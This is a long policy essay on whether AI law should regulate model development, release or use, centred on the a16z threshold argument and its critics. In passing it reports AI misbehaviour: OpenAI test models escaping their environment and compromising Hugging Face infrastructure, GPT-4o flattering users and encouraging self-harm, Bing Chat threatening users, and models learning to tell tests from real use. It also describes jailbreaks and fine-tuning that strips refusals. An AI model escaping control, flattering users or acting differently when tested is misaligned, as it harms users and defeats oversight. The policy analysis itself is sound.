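# When a new AI capability would justify regulating development rather than use

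## Development, release and use: where rules on AI can apply

A company trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model, tests it and releases it, and then other people use it. Lawmakers can impose a duty or a prohibition at any of these stages, and people who work on AI policy disagree about which to choose. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as central to AI policy. Advocates of regulating uses say this leaves developers free to experiment without licences or many technical standards. Advocates of regulating models reply that their approach puts the burden of compliance on developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they like.

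Rules on AI can apply to release as well as to development and use, and much of the disagreement over where to regulate is about release.

### One model from training to use

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, a company starts with a program full of numbers that mean nothing yet. It runs enormous amounts of text through the program and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the program is good at continuing the text. The company then trains the model further to answer questions, write computer code and refuse certain requests. The final numbers are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and strong enough computers can run the model.

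The law can already apply during development. In the European Union, a developer whose general-purpose model crosses a threshold, in practice one of computing power spent on training, must tell the European Commission within two weeks. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52* of the AI Act, the two weeks begin as soon as the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. That may well be before training ends, because developers have to plan training and book their computers in advance, according to the act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. This duty is light, since the developer only has to send a notice. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have gone much further. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have required developers of the most advanced models to put comprehensive safety and security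 protocols in place before they began training.

After building a model, a company tests it, and its own staff often start using it for their work before outsiders have access. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers this stage too (AGORA 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the duty is weak because it covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make.

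Models can cause harm at this stage even though no customer is involved. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. LawAI adds that it is uncertain how far the EU's act covers models that have not come to market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes legislation that would apply directly to this stage in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on the use of AI to build its own successors.

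These are all development-stage rules, meaning legal duties or limits that apply while a company trains or tests a model, before anyone outside the company uses it.

A release rule is a duty or limit on making a model available. SB 53 has a mild one, which requires the developer to publish a report on the model before or when it is released. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessment results, but nobody has to approve the report. A stronger rule would let the government block a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by US Senate negotiators that includes this power, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks that government have the power to stop or discourage a release when the model could well lead to a catastrophe.

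Finally, somebody uses the model to steal another person's identity, which was a crime before language models existed and still is. A use rule, in this sense, is a law against harmful conduct that applies whether or not AI was the tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan give identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material as examples. Such a rule places no obligations on the developer, and the police and the courts deal with the person who broke the law.

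"Use-based regulation" can also mean statutes that put compliance duties on every business that deploys AI for certain purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating use through such statutes can be just as onerous as regulating models, and often more so. Their objection does not apply to an ordinary law against fraud.

### Closed models, open weights and fine-tuning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, describes a scale of access that companies can give to their models. At one end, outsiders have no access. Further along, they can use the model through an app or send it requests from their own software. At the far end, they can download the weights. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available to outsiders only through the developer's own service. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, has weights that anyone can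 download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, because the developer keeps the training data and code private and may restrict use through a licence.

There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can study the model's internals, a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to an outside company, and people who can't afford to train a model can adapt it to a language that the big developers neglect.

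Fine-tuning adapts a finished model by training it further, usually on a small set of examples. This costs very little compared with the original training. It can add abilities and can also remove the model's refusals, which are behaviours learned in training and stored in the same weights as everything else. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo such protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, cites evidence that harmless, commonly used training data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

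The skill needed to remove a model's safeguards is less of a barrier than it looks, because one capable team can remove them and put the altered model online for everyone else. Hardware is more of a barrier, since the largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

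A closed developer's deployment controls are the tools that depend on controlling access to the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) show that the developer loses nearly all of these controls when the weights are public.

| Deployment control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Users can switch them off |
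| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can watch the traffic | The developer cannot see what people run on their own machines |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can turn a customer away | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| Updated safeguards | One fix reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model off or restore an older version | Existing copies go on working |

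Two OpenAI releases show why the last row matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind its chatbot. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted over three million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and published a better version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Hosting sites can also delete files, which will stop casual wrongdoers but not determined ones. The US agency NTIA noted in its 2024 report to the president on open-weight models that the French company Mistral had released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing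 system designed so that no single party controls it.

The left-hand side of the table makes closed models look slightly better than they are. Users find prompts that get around a closed model's safeguards (jailbreaks), and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can abuse to override safeguards. Thieves could also steal the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Still, the developer of a closed model can act on problems it discovers. It can also publish the weights later, a step it cannot reverse. Some developers therefore release models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

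### What "development" covers

A ban on publishing a model's weights falls between a rule on development, in the strict sense, and a rule on use. It leaves the company free to train whatever it likes, but it applies before any user has done anything wrong. People therefore classify it differently. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a set of podcast notes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent of regulating development, says that uncertainty about regulation is already doing damage, including by discouraging open-source releases. "Development" there evidently includes release. SB 53 instead defines "deploy" to include letting others modify or copy a model, which makes publishing the weights a kind of release. Someone thinking of SB 1047 will take "regulating development" to mean imposing duties that begin before training.

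Two people can therefore agree that the law should leave development alone but disagree about whether a government may forbid people from downloading a model. That disagreement has become a practical one. Masnick (2026) recounts that in July 2026 most of the AI industry signed an open letter, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia, against a possible US ban or limit on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed some days later. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it also opposed a ban.

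Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason for care in publishing them. It is not by itself a reason to restrict training, because a model that stays on the company's servers remains under the company's control. A rule on development needs a further justification, such as that a model can do harm during testing, that somebody may steal it, or that its owner will be under too much pressure to release it once it exists. These may all be true, but each needs its own evidence, and a ban on publishing weights would not prevent harm during testing or theft.

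Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate companies rather than models or uses. The duties they propose would fall on any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A spending threshold determines which companies a rule covers but not when it applies, so it can be combined with duties at any stage. SB 53 already mixes these approaches to some extent. It applies to models above a certain amount of training computation, and it imposes its heavier duties, at both testing and release, only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

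### Marginal risk and the question in dispute

Almost everyone in this argument appeals to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. For example, a model that explains how to open a cheap padlock adds almost no risk if a search engine finds the same explanation in a locksmith's video. The model does add risk if it can analyze a photograph of a particular lock and correct a beginner's mistakes until the lock opens.

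It is difficult to choose what a new model should be compared with. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model), so a Californian developer cannot argue that a rival's model gives the same answer. NTIA does include other models in the comparison, and asks what a future release would add to the weights that are already public. Under that approach, each release in a long series can add very little risk while the total grows a great deal, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises.

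Whether a new capability justifies regulating how companies build or release a model, as well as punishing people who misuse it, depends partly on how bad the harm could be and partly on what anyone could still do about it afterwards. It depends just as much on what counts as sufficient evidence. NTIA observed that most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive too late.

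There are four main positions on when to regulate AI development rather than use. Martin Casado of a16z, among others, would regulate only use until someone has shown a risk that is new compared with existing computer systems and that nobody can contain once the technology is released. The other three positions are responses to this threshold. A second group would act before anyone has shown harm, because waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", according to a warning quoted in the California State Assembly analysis. A third group would decide now which findings will trigger which response, much as Tse and colleagues set "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" that suspend a release. A fourth group expects dangerous capabilities to spread however the law regulates models, and would put the effort into defences such as screening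 orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software before attackers find the flaws.

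## The case for regulating use until a risk is shown and cannot be contained

Martin Casado invests in AI and computing infrastructure for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and previously worked on network security with the US intelligence community. In January 2026 he discussed AI law on the firm's podcast with Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. All three want lawmakers to target harmful uses and leave model development alone until, as a16z puts it in the episode's summary, people understand AI's marginal risks better. Perault asked how this would work for a company like OpenAI, which both develops a model and sells a product built on it.

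Casado said that if you could develop something you couldn't contain, and could show that it carried a risk that today's computers don't, "then you may have the conversation" about regulating development. He added that nobody had shown anything of the kind, and that until somebody does there is "no point in regulating the development".

Senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when they are considering a move that could affect technology companies' AI plans, Bloomberg Law reported in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The firm also has money at stake, because its funds hold investments in many AI developers, including open-source ones, according to a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025).

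### What the three conditions require

Casado's three conditions, proof, newness and the impossibility of containment, are all vaguer than they sound.

A risk can be shown before any harm occurs. An engineer, for example, can show that a bridge will fail under a given load before it does. Casado's wording allows for this kind of proof, and his *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) asks for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", which presumably includes laboratory tests. Ramaswamy seems to want more. On the podcast he said that society has to deal with risks "as they actualize themselves", because people are bad at imagining them in a vacuum. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's July open letter, which a16z signed and Microsoft hosts, refers to protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a model reliably broke into a well-defended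 network in a sealed test, that might satisfy Casado, but on a literal reading of the letter it would not yet be a real harm.

Newness is harder to define. Casado's 2024 essay defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy to handle it". The term usually means the amount of risk that a model adds, which can be enormous even when the class of risk is old. A model that let a thousand times as many people commit an old crime would arguably be such a case. The definition is also close to circular. Saying that new policy should wait for a marginal risk is little help if a risk counts as marginal only when it calls for a new kind of policy. Casado's own examples suggest a broader standard than his definition. One is the internet worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Another is that the United States became more vulnerable than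 other nations by relying more heavily on computers, which looks like a difference of degree that grew large enough to matter.

Casado does not define containment either. Ramaswamy took him to be talking about Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A system that escapes its makers would count as uncontained, but so might a more ordinary one. The signatories of the July letter accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. If containment means that the developer can recall a model, no open-weight model can be contained, and the argument depends entirely on whether the risk is real and new. The signatories would presumably reply that society can contain a harm without containing the model, for instance by repairing the software that attackers would target. That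 may be true of only some harms.

Meeting all of the conditions only starts a discussion. Casado does not say that the law should then restrict anything, and a duty to test, a delay before publishing weights and a ban on training would each still need its own argument. A moment earlier he had gone further, saying that if somebody could show that a method of development was itself damaging, "you'd say, don't do that". Perault suggested FraudGPT, a chatbot for criminals, as an example. Casado answered that even this would be a case of use, so the development harms he has in mind must be very few.

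### Why the burden of proof falls on the regulator

The threshold puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to change existing law. Casado describes computer law as an equilibrium that took decades to reach, between what honest people can do with a technology and what criminals can do with it, and between innovation and safety. That law already applies to AI, since fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Changing it could hold back medical research, or handicap defenders while attackers carry on as before, so it requires a better reason than "maybe it's dangerous". A legislator who can't say what is different about AI also can't tell whether a rule will address the danger, miss it or make it worse. Casado cites the Berkeley security researcher Dawn Song, a co-author of a paper on evidence-based AI policy, for the view that marginal risk is still an open research question.

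This is the best part of the case, and it doesn't depend on AI being harmless. It has most force against detailed restrictions, which burden people without protecting them if legislators guess wrong about the danger. It has much less force against a duty to test a model and report the results, because legislators can impose that duty before they know how dangerous the model is.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that rules on development do not directly protect consumers. Compliance rules about a model's mathematics do not change a fraudster's liability. Perault would rather focus on enforcement, by giving prosecutors technical training and improving coordination between agencies.

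That seems right for ordinary fraud. But use rules work mostly by catching people after the fact, and some of the best evidence that this is getting harder comes from the firm's own adviser, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security advisor. In a16z's March 2026 podcast *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, she explained that some countries shelter cybercriminals and that attackers now set up and clear away their infrastructure faster, so investigators struggle to find evidence. The laws for pursuing these people have meanwhile stayed much the same. Training more prosecutors in California won't help catch suspects whom a foreign government protects. Perault's argument is therefore weakest for the offenders who most concern people worried about catastrophic misuse.

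### Definitions and loopholes

A law on development has to define what is being developed. In the January conversation on the a16z podcast, Casado said that AI has no single definition, that past attempts at one now look silly, and that such laws therefore contain "tremendous loopholes". He thinks use is the only thing lawmakers can specify. Ramaswamy predicted that a statute about large language models would be irrelevant within about a generation of models, because its definition would not fit "world models", which learn to simulate an environment, or whatever comes after them. He would fill gaps in existing law with statutes that don't mention any particular technology.

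This is a good reason not to write a model's architecture into a statute, but it doesn't show that development is impossible to define. The thresholds in California's SB 53, training computation and revenue, don't depend on a theory of what AI is. The numbers will go out of date, but a legislature can revise them or replace them with a threshold based on what a model can do in a test.

The firm's own proposals need definitions of this kind. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which a16z published in December 2025, suggests that the law might require developers of "base models" to disclose who built a model, when they released it, its intended uses and a few other facts, with an exemption for less powerful models. Somebody will have to define a base model and decide how to measure its power. The roadmap also calls for parental consent before children under 13 use AI services, which is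 a rule about use but still needs a definition of AI.

### Internet protocols, malware and encryption

Much of the case rests on history. Perault points out that Congress helped the internet grow with a 1992 act and put no burdens on TCP/IP, the shared rules by which networked computers exchange data. The protocols behind websites and email also developed without such burdens, and people who used them to break the law were still held responsible. Perault compares this to how the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how hammers are made.

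The comparison with protocols is loose. A protocol describes how to pass messages and does nothing until somebody builds on it, whereas a trained model already has its abilities. The nearest thing in AI to a protocol is the published mathematics of training, which SB 53 does not regulate. As for the comparison with hammers, lawmakers do regulate how companies build other tools, such as cars and aircraft. Perault made this point to Casado on the podcast, speaking for an imagined policymaker. Casado replied that a computer in an aeroplane is subject to extra rules because of where it is deployed. That principle is reasonable for an aeroplane, but it gives little guidance for a model that people can use for almost any purpose, and least of all for one they run on their own machines.

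Ramaswamy, a former cybercrime prosecutor, offers a closer precedent. He says that creating malware is not in itself a crime in the United States, but transmitting it to compromise other people's computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Creating it is legal because penetration testers, who attack a client's systems to find weak points, use many of the same techniques, and nobody can reliably tell good code from bad while a programmer is writing it. A model that finds flaws in software poses the same difficulty, since defenders and attackers both want to know the flaws.

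Software law also restricts transfer, and a limit on transfer is a kind of release rule. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, opposes restrictions on open models in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), but he notes that government agencies use export controls to closely regulate the transfer of intrusion software, simulation technology and weapons control systems. Brooks calls these targeted interventions, suited to technology that was designed for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible application. Simulation technology does have other applications, so the law already goes further than his principle. Casado similarly concedes that export limits on computer chips have had "limited but likely positive outcomes".

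Encryption is the best precedent for their case. Law enforcement agencies once opposed strong encryption and wanted back doors, built-in ways for the police to read people's messages. Technologists answered that criminals would find the back doors too. Online shopping then came to depend on encryption, and Ramaswamy thinks the argument largely ended once people were using PGP, an encryption program, and could see what it was good for. The authorities feared PGP and could not contain or recall it, but society turned out to be able to live with it. This history is a reason to require that somebody show the risk, since the inability to contain a technology is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

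Casado concludes that back doors and attempts to "regulate math" always fail. But back doors fail because they weaken the product for everyone who uses it, and a test before release does not weaken a model. The history of encryption is therefore strong evidence against rules that weaken the product, but only slight evidence against other rules, such as required testing.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen social media's harms

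Perault raised an obvious objection on the a16z podcast. Lawmakers tried waiting for research on social media, some people say, and it didn't work.

Casado answered that social media is a use of the internet. It may be bad for children or for politics, and lawmakers may have been too timid about it, but hardly anybody thinks they should have prevented the internet to prevent social media. He is right that social media is a use. Still, legislatures could have regulated that use the whole time. If they did too little over two decades, then a policy of regulating only use has a practical problem, because it protects people only when legislatures act.

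Ramaswamy instead calls it a "fairy tale" that anyone in 1998, or when Facebook was still a site for college students, could have imagined what social media would become. He argues that people can work out what to regulate only once the risks have emerged. If he is right, the law has to rely on correcting mistakes. A social network is fairly easy to correct because one company runs it on its own servers and can change it for every user at once. This is also true of a closed model but not of an open-weight one, so the example is least helpful for open-weight models, which people disagree about most.

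Developers and governments have also named several of AI's feared harms in advance, and a16z's roadmap lists its own, including chemical and biological attacks. The better objection is that such predictions are often wrong, and Casado has good examples. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but by the end of 2024 models many times more powerful had been in use for years, with what he considered minimal effects on security threats. Deepfakes were supposed to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful case. These false alarms are a good reason to discount predictions that aren't backed by tests, but they are weak evidence about a later model with abilities GPT-2 lacked.

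### The cost to startups and open models

Casado's evidence about startups comes from his own work. He said that in the two weeks before the recording, an investor had withdrawn an offer to a startup because of uncertainty about regulation, and that losing the offer would probably kill the company. He also said that engineers he tries to recruit for AI startups ask about regulation all the time. Ramaswamy added that heavy rules will slow a large company with many lawyers but not stop it, while a company of two or three people has to choose between building and complying.

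Fixed costs burden small companies more, but lawmakers can exempt those companies. SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties, and a16z would exempt them from its own disclosure proposal. The story about the withdrawn offer is a single anecdote, and Casado himself attributes the withdrawal to uncertainty, since no rule yet existed. If uncertainty is the problem, a clear and modest rule might help founders more than the threshold would. Under the threshold, they know that the law may change as soon as somebody shows a new risk, but not what it will change to.

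His larger claim is that fear of regulation keeps US companies from publishing strong open-weight models, so students, academics and startups build on Chinese ones. He also gives two other causes. The leader in a technology usually keeps its product proprietary while the runner-up gives its own away, he says, and American developers worry about copyright lawsuits. But copyright law is the kind of old, general, technology-neutral law that a16z would like to rely on, so existing law can evidently deter developers too.

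The benefits at stake are large. Brooks counted more than 160,000 models that developers had adapted from Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and 140,000 from Meta's Llama. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025.

Advocates of regulating use also object to duties that an open developer cannot carry out. A law that requires developers to revoke licences bans open source in practice, because open-source licences are irrevocable. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions back to it, and Brooks compared this to making a paper company keep track of what its customers write. They have a point, because a government that wants to prohibit open weights should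 do so openly. But the developer can't comply because nobody controls the copies, which is also why critics of open weights are worried.

### Restriction as a last resort

Brooks offers the most careful version of the position, and he leaves room for more regulation than Casado does. He argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses "an unacceptable risk that cannot be mitigated through less costly means". He concedes that people can remove a model's refusals, sometimes trivially, and that withdrawing the model may be impossible. But the developer is only one of several safeguards. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair vulnerable software, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can watch who is buying.

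Brooks also asks for evidence above a minimum level of confidence. He says a risk depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. Confidence was low when he wrote in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* had described wide disagreement about loss of control over AI and had found no clear answer on whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders. Brooks concluded that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

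Disagreement among experts does not by itself support an estimate near zero, because the danger could be larger than people fear as well as smaller. Brooks's practical proposals are better than this inference because they deal with the ignorance directly. "If necessary", he writes, governments could require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with public institutes and document the reasons for releasing. He sees few serious objections to that much transparency. So a leading opponent of restriction is prepared to accept a development-stage rule that produces information without blocking anything.

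a16z goes a little way in the same direction in its roadmap, suggesting that a technical federal office could identify, test and benchmark dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. The threshold badly needs something like this, because the absence of proof means very little if nobody has the job of looking for new risks. But the firm does not say whether developers would have to submit models, whether testing would happen before release, or what would follow a bad result.

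The roadmap also draws a conclusion about hacking before the office has measured anything. It says that AI will let people with minimal technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, but that it creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, because attackers could gain more than defenders. A small hospital, for example, may not install the better defences in time.

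### What a16z has said since the spring of 2026

By March 2026, speakers on a16z's own podcast were describing hacking in ways that are hard to reconcile with the roadmap of three months earlier. Neuberger said the threat landscape had "fundamentally changed", since attackers could now probe every part of a network continuously. Sam Jones, who runs the security company Method Security, said that a year earlier AI had only sped up known techniques, but that it was now good at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and was helping to generate new methods. When Ramaswamy asked about the "net new risks", Neuberger pointed to adaptable attacks on defenders who don't use AI themselves. She nevertheless expects defence to gain more in the end, because so much of it is still manual, and she recommends adopting defensive AI faster and sharing more information.

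In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that major companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure, and that officials in the Trump administration began to show interest in clamping down on AI risks. Ramaswamy and Perault published their essay on open source on 28 April, after the announcement, but did not mention the model. They told policymakers to "ban the bans" and to beware of "bans in disguise". They also called the marginal risks of open weights "in many cases, speculative", relying on by then old evidence that NTIA had gathered for its 2024 report.

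A more direct reply to Mythos came from outside the firm, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. The piece grants that the model's stated abilities are very strong, and it fairly describes the worry that an open-weight equivalent may arrive before the world's digital infrastructure is ready for it. But it objects that critics of open models have reduced many unknowns to one simple, broad policy, which could weaken cybersecurity.

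In July a16z signed the open letter, which grants that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, considers open models critical for security and competition, and two days later he discussed the push to restrict them in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). The next day *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) came out, with a full title ending in "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". In it, the former Microsoft executive argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it.

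So the firm's account of the danger has changed more than its advice. Its position may still be shifting. Zvi (2026), who supports two new California bills on AI, remarks in the December post *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* that "even Ben Horowitz" has joined OpenAI's leaders in speaking up about the issue. But neither the April essay nor the July letter contains a judgement on whether Mythos poses a risk that earlier computers did not, or specifies a finding that would be enough to start the conversation Casado offered in January.

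## The case for acting before harm is shown

People who reject the threshold mostly agree with Casado that law should rest on evidence, but disagree with him about when that evidence will arrive. If a developer can't take back a release, evidence from how people use the model comes too late to affect that release.

### The timing argument

For open-weight models, the argument runs like this:

1. A future open-weight model could let people do severe harm that other defences would not stop.
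2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
3. Convincing evidence of the harm will come only from what people do with the model after its release.
4. A release rule can prevent the harm only if it applies before the weights are public.
5. So a government that waits for convincing evidence will act too late.

Defenders of the threshold accept premise 4 because nobody can recall published weights. Casado would deny premise 3. Researchers can test a model before anyone releases it, and the main reply to the argument is that closed models usually gain a dangerous ability first, which gives lawmakers time to respond before an open-weight model matches it. Ramaswamy can't give this reply, because he thinks society should deal with risks once they materialise, which makes premise 3 true almost by definition. He has to deny premise 1 instead.

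The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give some support for denying premise 1 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. Slow adoption is reassuring about accidents, because a regulator has years to watch if a hospital takes years to adopt a model, but less so about misuse, because criminals can use a model against the hospital whether or not it has adopted one.

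Evidence of harm from an open-weight model comes too late to prevent that release, but lawmakers can still use it to stop the next one, much as they learn from other accidents. The argument for acting before harm is shown therefore has its full force only if a single release could be disastrous, or if copies of one model would go on doing damage for years. It also supports only a rule on releasing open weights, not a limit on training.

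Casado's answer to premise 3 works only if somebody runs the tests and tells the government what they found.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprotected when the harm comes. The report recommends no policy, and it can fairly be cited in support of either acting early or waiting.

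Legal thresholds based on training computation are a good example for those who would wait until harm is shown. These thresholds may pick out the wrong models, because developers have found that they can improve a model a great deal by letting it use more computing power when it answers.

The case against waiting rests on how slowly evidence accumulates. The best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Results from tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the world, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an update to the 2025 edition of their report because a yearly one was too slow.

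Some developers have already acted without proof of harm. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models before release because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They were deciding about their own products, which takes less justification than passing a law that binds everyone.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced the same dilemma. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he thought regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counts predictions as evidence along with observed harms. Between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, evidence grew that models add to the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers reported "capability jumps", according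 to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). A law drafted in March would have rested on old information by June. But a defender of the threshold can point out that the new evidence came from developers, without a catastrophe having occurred.

### How demands for proof have delayed regulation

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the fullest argument against positions like Casado's, and quotes him as one of its examples. Its historical argument draws on *Merchants of Doubt*, in which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how industries fought regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, the industries promoted biased research that cast doubt on the danger, then told the public there wasn't enough evidence to act.

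Casper and colleagues argue that people now talk about AI the way others once talked about tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations that are quite hard to tell apart and ask the reader to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

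However, this doesn't prove much, because people make the same demand for more evidence whether the danger they doubt is real or imaginary. The danger was real in all four historical cases, and a fair count would include false alarms, such as the one over GPT-2 that Casado likes to mention. Tobacco is a particularly awkward comparison, because by 1965 researchers had plenty of data on smokers who had fallen ill, which the industry was disputing, whereas nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI.

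The ozone layer is a better parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to check. Casper and colleagues mostly want this kind of checking for AI.

### Who produces the evidence

They also argue that the existing evidence understates the risks, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web search assistant that went on to threaten some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what caused it. Other harms are difficult to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people openly, for example, but the model may still associate that group with worse qualities, which is harder to detect. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before the one that killed its crew in 1986.

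Another concern is who funds the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that most computer science academics have received money from a big technology company or worked for one. They especially criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Dawn Song, the researcher Casado relies on, helped to write. Five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had business ties that the article didn't list. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the affiliations themselves were still not listed.

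Undeclared interests are a good reason to check an argument more carefully, though the argument may still be right. Companies can also gain by exaggerating the danger. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that many people see AI companies' warnings as marketing, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Casper and colleagues deal only with the bias towards playing risks down. If the evidence is biased both ways, assuming that things are worse than they look cannot alone correct for it, and the case for independent testing becomes stronger.

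### Duties that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help people understand the risk.

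They propose fifteen measures, none of which assumes that any particular risk is real:

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Knowing which advanced models exist | Registration, even of models the developer won't release; basic facts and intended behaviour; records of computing power |
| Finding the risks | A government AI institute; risk assessments by the developer; assessments by outsiders; a plan for reducing the risks |
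| Keeping control | Descriptions of security measures; records of any procedures for shutting a model down |
| Learning from use | Reports on uses and effects after release; reports of serious incidents; labels on AI-generated content |
| Making the documents count | Publication with sensitive parts removed; courts' power to compare a developer's documents with its rivals'; protection for whistleblowers |

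The measures in the last row are there because companies have a good reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help the other side in court. A company that is legally required to record the fault can no longer protect itself by keeping quiet, and has a reason to fix it.

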